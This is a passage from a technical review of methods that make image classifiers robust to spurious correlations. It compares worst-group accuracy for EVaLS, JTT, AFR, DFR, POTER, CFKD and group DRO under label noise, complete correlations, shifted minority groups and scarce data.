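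Replacing group labels with inferred environments changed the result by at most 1.4 points. On CelebA, EVaLS did better than AFR and SELF, which use group labels for selection, but its average accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 95.5% for ERM.

The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for EVaLS, because LaBonte and colleagues (2023) reached 92.6% on the same validation data with class-balanced retraining alone. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining reached only 73.7%, so EVaLS's 85.3% is much stronger evidence.

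#### How good are the inferred environments?

Ghaznavi and colleagues measure how well EIIL separates the groups by comparing the minority group's share of a class in the two environments. The difference was 50.5 points for waterbirds, 16.6 points for landbirds, and 14.1 points for blond people on CelebA. On CivilComments it was 0.8 points for the toxic class, and on MultiNLI it was 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the classes. They therefore don't apply EVaLS to the text datasets and limit it to data with spurious correlations. However, calculating this difference requires group labels, so a user without them can't check how well the environments separate the groups.

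The criterion also works less well with some other methods. With EIIL environments for selection, DFR lost at most 3 points, reaching 92.2% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, but it still used group labels for retraining. AFR fell from 90.4% to 82.6% on Waterbirds and from 82.0% to 72.5% on CelebA. AFR achieved about the same CelebA result with an untuned γ of 4, so the inferred environments helped little in tuning it.

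Splitting the selection part by the ERM network's errors instead of with EIIL gave 82.1% on Waterbirds and 79.2% on UrbanCars, but only 48.4% on CelebA, about the same as ERM. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute the CelebA result to mislabelled and corrupted images, which end up in the error environments, so selection favours models that fit them.

This result is puzzling because separating the network's errors from its correct predictions maximises EIIL's objective on a two-class task. EIIL probably does not reach that maximum. Examples that the network classifies correctly with high confidence contribute almost nothing to the objective, so their assignment stays close to random. Many of them therefore end up in the same environment as the errors, where they dilute the mislabelled examples. If this explanation is right, EVaLS benefits from incomplete optimisation, and its results may depend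 on the number of steps.

Ghaznavi and colleagues also replaced the trained last layer with a random one and split the data by whether the random layer classified each image correctly. This gave 88.7% on Waterbirds, 82.4% on UrbanCars and 78.1% on CelebA. The random layer was not trained on the labels, so any useful separation must come from how the network's features already group the images. The results can vary a lot with the random weights, and on CelebA the standard deviation was 5.1 points.

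#### Spurious features that nobody has labelled

Group labels for one spurious feature can draw attention away from another. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this with a dataset they built, Dominoes-CMF. The top half of each image shows a vehicle or an animal, which determines the label. The bottom half shows a digit or a piece of clothing, which matches the label 75% of the time, in red or green, which matches it 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. DFR and EVaLS-GL received labels for the type of object in the bottom half but not for its colour. The test groups take both into account:

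| Worst-group accuracy | Colour matches 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.3% | 50.6% | 36.8% |
| DFR | 70.7% | 60.2% | 42.7% |
| EVaLS-GL | 70.1% | 63.6% | 48.5% |
| EVaLS | 73.0% | 67.1% | 51.2% |

EVaLS did best at every level of the unlabelled correlation, and its lead over DFR grew as that correlation became stronger. Its lead over EVaLS-GL was within the variation between runs at 85% and 90%. The gains came with a drop in average accuracy, from about 95–97% with ERM to 78–82% with EVaLS. At the 95% level, DFR with labels for both features was almost 35 points better than DFR with labels for one, and EVaLS closed only about a quarter of that gap.

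### When the reference model relies on the core feature

Lin and colleagues proved that the core feature can't be identified from inputs and labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues say their results are consistent with this proof because EVaLS reduces a trained model's reliance on its own shortcuts without trying to identify the core feature. This approach still assumes that the feature the model relies on most is the spurious one.

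Colored MNIST shows what happens to each criterion when that assumption fails. Suppose someone has to choose between a classifier that uses only shape and one that uses only colour, with validation data like the training data. The reference model also uses only one feature, and the inferred environments separate its correct answers from its errors. In the first two cases shape is core, and in the third colour is core:

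| | Reference model uses | Worst-class accuracy, shape / colour | Worst-environment accuracy, shape / colour | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 25% of labels flipped | Colour | 75% / 85% | 75% / 0% | Shape |
| Colored MNIST, 5% of labels flipped | Shape | 95% / 85% | 0% / 85% | Shape |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% / 85% | 75% / 0% | Colour |

Worst-environment accuracy leads to the right choice only in the first case, where the reference model relies on the spurious feature. Worst-class accuracy, which doesn't use a reference model, leads to the right choice only in the other two cases, where the reference model relies on the core feature. It succeeds there because the core feature is also the more predictive one.

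Other ways of estimating the bias can also favour the wrong feature, but in different cases. XRM uses the errors of two cross-trained networks to assign group labels to the validation set, so if both networks learned shape in the second case, it would penalise shape. A self-supervised network learns features without class labels, so label noise wouldn't affect it. If its features separated the images by colour, and the groups combined colour with class, worst-group accuracy would favour models that use shape in all three cases. Shape is the right feature for both versions of Colored MNIST but the wrong one for MCOLOR, which has the same data as the first case.

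If two criteria favour very different settings, a user at least learns that the choice depends on which feature is core, and can look at the examples where the two resulting classifiers disagree.

### Hidden uses of group labels

This table lists how the experiments discussed so far chose their settings:

| Method | Basis for choosing settings | Group labels for selection |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure, JTT | Worst-group validation accuracy | Yes |
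| EIIL with group DRO, AFR, SELF, DFR | Worst-group validation accuracy | Yes |
| EDNIL | Validation data with the same correlations as the training data | No |
| XRM | Number of replaced labels, then inferred groups | No |
| EVaLS | Accuracy on the worst inferred environment | No |

Recent work still uses worst-group accuracy for selection. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (November 2025), Park, Kim and colleagues add a penalty to group DRO that discourages the last layer from using differences between groups of the same class. They state that they selected the best version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods they list as needing no group labels at any stage, such as ERM and class reweighting. This treats the methods alike, but the results don't show how any of them would perform for a user without group labels.

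Choosing hyperparameters with group labels doesn't guarantee good results either. Park and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for JTT of 72.0% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA, taken from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. These are well below the 86.7% and 81.1% that Liu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the learning rates searched in that comparison ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01, which excludes the 0.00001 that Liu and colleagues had chosen for both datasets.

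Park and colleagues also combine their method with environments from EIIL to simulate a case without group labels. On Colored MNIST, the combination reached an average test accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for EIIL with group DRO. But they list 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no validation images for this experiment. Unless they carried over hyperparameters from other experiments, they must have chosen them on the training or test data, and choosing by worst-group accuracy would again require the colour labels. Their main Colored MNIST experiments do have a validation set, but its colours are balanced 50:50, so even choosing by average accuracy on it uses group information.

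## Settings that break the methods' assumptions

In the standard benchmarks, most labels are correct, every group has at least a few training examples, and the minority groups look much the same in training and testing. When one of these conditions doesn't hold, a method can perform poorly even with well-chosen hyperparameters.

### Label noise

JTT upweights the training images that its reference model misclassifies, which include mislabelled images as well as birds on unusual backgrounds. Because minority groups are so small, mislabelled images can outnumber them even when label noise is low. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels flip at random, about 350 landbirds on land get the label "waterbird", while about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep it. Landbirds then make up 87% of the images with a land background and the label "waterbird". Knowing the backgrounds doesn't solve this,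 because group DRO would put all of these roughly 400 images in the same group.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels at random to compare several methods. One of them, KNN-RAD, corrects labels using those of similar examples and then retrains the last layer. END uses a model's uncertainty to find examples that are probably free of spurious cues, and trains a second network on more copies of them. POTER is the paper's own method. These are the worst-group accuracies at three levels of added noise:

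| | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

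The figures for JTT and END come from an earlier paper, so small differences from the other rows mean little. JTT's collapse is too large to be explained by the difference in source, and its upweighting could easily cause it. Suppose the reference model recognises landbirds on land, so that only the mislabelled ones enter the error set. With 30% noise and λ = 100, the mislabelled images have about 43 times the total weight of the correctly labelled ones, so the second model learns to classify landbirds on land as waterbirds.

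AFR held up much better on CivilComments, where 30% noise lowered its worst-group accuracy only from 66.2% to 63.3%. Jo and colleagues (2026) suggest that tuning on clean validation data favours nearly uniform weights when the training labels are noisy. With such weights, AFR still balances the classes, which is most of what is needed on this dataset.

#### Weights from optimal transport

POTER doesn't use losses or errors to compute its weights. Instead, it compares each training example with a reference set of validation examples that have group labels:

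1. Turn every image into a list of features with a pretrained network that has not trained on the task.
2. Choose the reference set. By default, it contains only examples that go against the spurious correlation.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples onto the reference examples, where the cost is the squared distance between their features. This is an optimal transport problem.
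4. Compute each training example's potential f_i, which measures how the total cost would change if that example had more weight.
5. Give low-potential examples more weight, make the total weight of each class equal, and train one network by ERM on the weighted data.

Before class balancing and a cap on the largest weights, the weight of example i is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

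where τ sets how sharply the weights favour low potentials. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" looks unlike the waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets a low weight. Without added noise, POTER gives waterbirds on land about 10 times the average weight and landbirds on land about a third of it.

Weighting training examples by distance alone works less well than solving POTER's transport problem. When Jo and colleagues based the weights on distances to the nearest reference examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER. With plain distances, any number of similar training examples can get high weights from the same few reference examples, whereas the transport problem limits the total weight each reference example can give.

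#### Noise within minority groups

Label noise can do more damage when it affects only the minority groups. If a waterbird on land is labelled "landbird", its label matches its background. A reference model that relies on the background will predict that label, so the image never enters the error set. Flipping 60% of the labels in the two Waterbirds minority groups changes only about 144 labels, or 3% of the training set, but it raises the agreement between background and label from 95% to 98% and leaves only 22 correctly labelled waterbirds on land.

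KNN-RAD was the only other method in this experiment. These are the worst-group accuracies at three levels of noise within the minority groups:

| | Waterbirds, 10% | 30% | 60% | CelebA, 10% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-RAD | 88.1% | 72.6% | 7.5% | 79.4% | 73.3% | 63.7% |
| POTER | 90.0% | 86.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.8% |

POTER's robustness depends on reliable information about the groups, because the method uses validation group labels to build the reference set and choose settings. In the experiments with random noise, the reference set contained both examples that fit the correlation and examples that contradict it. In those with noise within minority groups, it contained only examples that contradict the correlation. Someone who doesn't know what kind of noise to expect would have to try both kinds of reference set.

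Some errors in the reference labels are tolerable. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 82.5% with 30% of the reference labels flipped, even though the flips meant that about 60% of the reference images labeled "waterbird" showed landbirds.

Jo and colleagues also tested a version without group labels on Waterbirds. It used the whole validation set as the reference set, chose settings by average accuracy and reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%. But the backgrounds in that validation set are balanced within each class, so the data still contained group information. They also added no label noise in this experiment.

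### A complete correlation

If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, a rule that uses only the background classifies every training image correctly. This is true under any weighting of the images, so upweighting can't make the background less useful. There are no minority examples for a reference model's errors to identify, and no split of the data can produce environments in which the background predicts the label differently. DFR can't build a balanced set unless minority examples come from another source. In the Dominoes experiments, a new last layer could still decode some core features from a network trained on a complete correlation, but only because the layer was fitted to balanced data.

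Correcting the classifier therefore takes new information about which feature should not matter.

#### Pairs that differ only in the spurious feature

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, supply this information as pairs of images with the same core feature but different spurious features, such as the same bird on land and on water. Each training step then updates the network twice. The first update, with gradient g_C, makes the network treat the two images in each pair more alike, while keeping images from different classes apart. The second update is an ordinary step on the training data, but its size depends on δ, the share of pairs for which the network predicts two different classes. If g is the ordinary gradient, the second update uses

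$$g_T=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\lVert g_C\rVert\,\dfrac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}&\text{if }\delta\ge\tau\\[8pt]g,\text{ shortened if necessary to }2\lVert g_C\rVert&\text{if }\delta<\tau\end{cases}$$

On the bird images, α = 0.1 and τ = 0.1 worked best. With these values, if the network's two predictions differ on at least 10% of the pairs, the gradient for the ordinary step is a tenth as long as the correction gradient.

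Surner and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are perfectly correlated in the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 86.3% with 124 pairs and 83.9% with 40, compared with 37.9% for ERM. Each pair contains one image that goes against the correlation, so 124 pairs supply about half as many such images as the 240 in the ordinary Waterbirds training set.

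They also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 62.7% for ERM. The same method works for both tasks because the pairs determine which feature is core.

The method did less well on CelebA, where an image editor changed the gender of the person in each photograph. With 1,208 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 74.7% (standard deviation 8.1 points), compared with 81.1% for JTT. Surner and colleagues attribute this to the pairs, because editing a person's apparent gender often changes the hair too and leaves artefacts. JTT can also learn from the blond men in the CelebA training set. Pairs are most useful when such examples are missing, provided that someone knows the spurious feature and can change it cleanly.

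#### Counterfactual examples checked by a teacher

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature in advance. CFKD starts with a trained classifier and uses an image generator to slightly alter training images until the classifier's prediction flips. A teacher, either a person or another model, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier.

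For example, the generator might edit an image of a blond woman to make the classifier predict non-blond. If the classifier relies on gender, the result may be an image of a blond man. The teacher still labels it blond, which adds an example of the rare group to the training data.

Bender and colleagues found that CFKD remained effective on two datasets where the spurious feature was completely correlated with the label, a setting in which DFR can't be applied. In one dataset, the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is spurious. In the other, the task is to recognise smiling faces, and a watermark is spurious.

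CFKD gets its information from a teacher, which in most of the experiments was a network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such data could simply train the classifier on them. A human teacher also improved the classifier on the squares, although the correlation there was weaker. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The improvement also depends on the generator. On tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD raised average accuracy over the groups from 55.3% to 78.7% with one generator, but three others brought no improvement.

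### Several spurious features at once

Correcting one spurious feature can make a classifier rely more on another. The earlier example with a bird signal and a background signal shows how. Add an object beside the bird that also matches the class in 95% of images, and assume that the three signals err independently. The best weights on the training data are 2.20 for the bird and 2.94 each for the background and the object. Balancing the backgrounds reduces the background's weight to zero but leaves the other two unchanged:

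| Features that match the class | Share of training images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after balancing backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object | 90.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Background only | 4.75% | 90% | 0% |
| Object only | 4.75% | 90% | 100% |
| Neither | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |

Before the correction, the background and the object cancel out when they disagree, so the prediction depends on the bird. After the correction, the background no longer offsets the object, which has more weight than the bird. Accuracy therefore drops from 90% to zero on images where the background matches the bird but the object does not. If the groups are defined by class and background alone, worst-group accuracy hides this drop, rising from 85.5% to 95%.

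Selecting examples by a reference model's errors doesn't solve the problem either. The original classifier gets every image wrong when neither the background nor the object matches the class, but only a tenth of those where exactly one does. In about four fifths of its errors, the network misread the bird. An error set would therefore contain few of the examples that show that the background or the object is unreliable.

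Balancing both features would remove both correlations, but the groups become very small because each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of groups. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds, and in a class of that size only about three images would go against both correlations.

In Ghaznavi and colleagues' experiments on Dominoes-CMF, DFR did much worse with labels for only one spurious feature than with labels for both, which supports this concern. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD can handle several spurious features because it generates varied counterfactuals, but their experiments don't vary the number of spurious features.

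### Minority groups that change between training and testing

Raising a group's weight helps only if its training examples resemble the ones the classifier will be applied to later. This assumption is risky for a small group. On Waterbirds, for example, any peculiarity of the few images that AFR weights most heavily strongly influences the classifier.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tests minority groups that change between training and testing. In its version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training but all wear them in testing. In Colored MNIST, the images in one minority group are rotated by 90 degrees at test time.

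Their method extends group DRO to guard against such changes. It lets each example's representation z_i move a short distance, in whichever direction increases the loss most:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\;\max_{\lVert z'-z_i\rVert\,\le\,\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\ell(\theta;z',y_i)$$

Here ε is a setting and n_g is the group's size, so examples in smaller groups can move further. On the ordinary Waterbirds training set, a waterbird on land could move about eight times as far as a landbird on land.

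The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original data, followed by the result with the changed minority group. DFR retrains its last layer on a balanced part of the training set here:

| | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 59.8% → 28.0% | 90.2% → 89.2% | 80.7% → 50.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% → 65.9% | 90.6% → 91.7% | 89.3% → 59.8% |
| Group DRO with movement | 73.6% → 71.8% | 90.8% → 93.7% | 90.4% → 72.1% |

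Group DRO did better on the changed version of Waterbirds because the original has wrong labels. Jo and colleagues (2025) report that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO reached 94.1% on the original data and the new method 95.1%, so the change lowered both results slightly.

Group DRO's drop of almost 30 points on CelebA may overstate the effect of the change, because blond men with glasses may be harder to classify regardless of the training data. Comparing methods on the same test set avoids this problem, and in that comparison the new method scored 12 points higher than group DRO.

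The experiment with changed groups tested only methods that use group labels. It didn't include JTT, AFR or EIIL, but they are unlikely to do better, because they would have to find the same unrepresentative examples before learning from them.

### Scarce data

Many medical datasets are much smaller than the standard benchmarks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, imitated this with datasets of 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of each dataset, the spurious feature matches the label 98% of the time in both the training and validation sets, so each of the two minority groups has only eight training and two validation images. The networks start from random weights, without pretrained features.

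These numbers make model selection very unreliable. With two images per minority group, validation accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one classifier is right on 80% of minority examples and another on 50%, and both do equally well on the majority groups. The worse classifier matches or beats the better one on the four minority validation images 28% of the time. Comparing dozens of settings increases the risk of choosing badly.

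The study also includes Follicles, a real dataset of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell primordial follicles from growing ones by their cell layers, but growing follicles are usually larger, so a rule that uses only size is right for 82% of the images. The smallest group, small growing follicles, has 117 images. With a tenth of the data used for validation, only about 12 images from this group are available for choosing settings.

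Delzer and Bender compare CFKD with DFR, group DRO and two methods that suppress the direction of the spurious feature in a network's representation. All except CFKD need group labels, so Delzer and Bender run the others once with true labels and once with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a heatmap of which parts of each image influenced the prediction, then clusters the heatmaps. If one cluster highlights a watermark and another highlights mouths, a person can label whole clusters instead of single images.

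They conclude that SpRAy struggles when the spurious feature is complex or the imbalance is severe. A feature such as gender affects many parts of a face, and eight images can hardly form a clear cluster. They also find that CFKD improves classifiers most consistently, and that choosing settings is unreliable because the validation data lacks minority examples. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so this isn't an independent test of it.

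The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues gives figures for similar conditions, with 1,000 images for each of the first four datasets. It reports average accuracy over the four groups instead of worst-group accuracy, so a classifier that uses only the spurious feature scores 50%. Group DRO and DFR had true group labels:

| | Original network | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
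| Smiling, watermark | 51.3% | 53.0% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Tissue, hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

On the squares and the smiling faces, DFR hardly improved on the original network even with correct group labels. Either the network had not learned the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use it, or there was too little balanced data to fit that layer. A method that has to guess the groups would have the same problem. CFKD did best partly because its teacher was trained on data without the spurious correlation.

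### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models might make these corrections unnecessary if their features already separated the core feature from the spurious one. Bender and colleagues tested this on the tissue images with UNI, a large model pretrained on pathology images. They used it both with frozen features and with fine-tuning on the biased data. These are the average accuracies over the groups:

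| | Small network trained from scratch | UNI, fine-tuned | UNI, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 55.3% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| DFR | 71.9% | 68.3% | 73.6% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 70.6% | 75.2% |

UNI started well ahead of the small network but still did much worse than the best corrected classifier. DFR, again with true group labels, improved the small network by 16.6 points, but frozen UNI by only 3.0 and fine-tuned UNI by 0.4. Fine-tuning on biased data seems to have made UNI's features slightly less useful for this task. These results come from one dataset, where the hospital's colour cast may be unusually hard to separate from the tissue.

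Jo and colleagues (2026) replaced the features that POTER uses to compute its weights with those of SigLIP 2, a large model pretrained on images and text, and kept the other settings unchanged. Waterbirds on land still got about six times the weight of waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.9%, while average accuracy rose from 92.7% to 95.2%.
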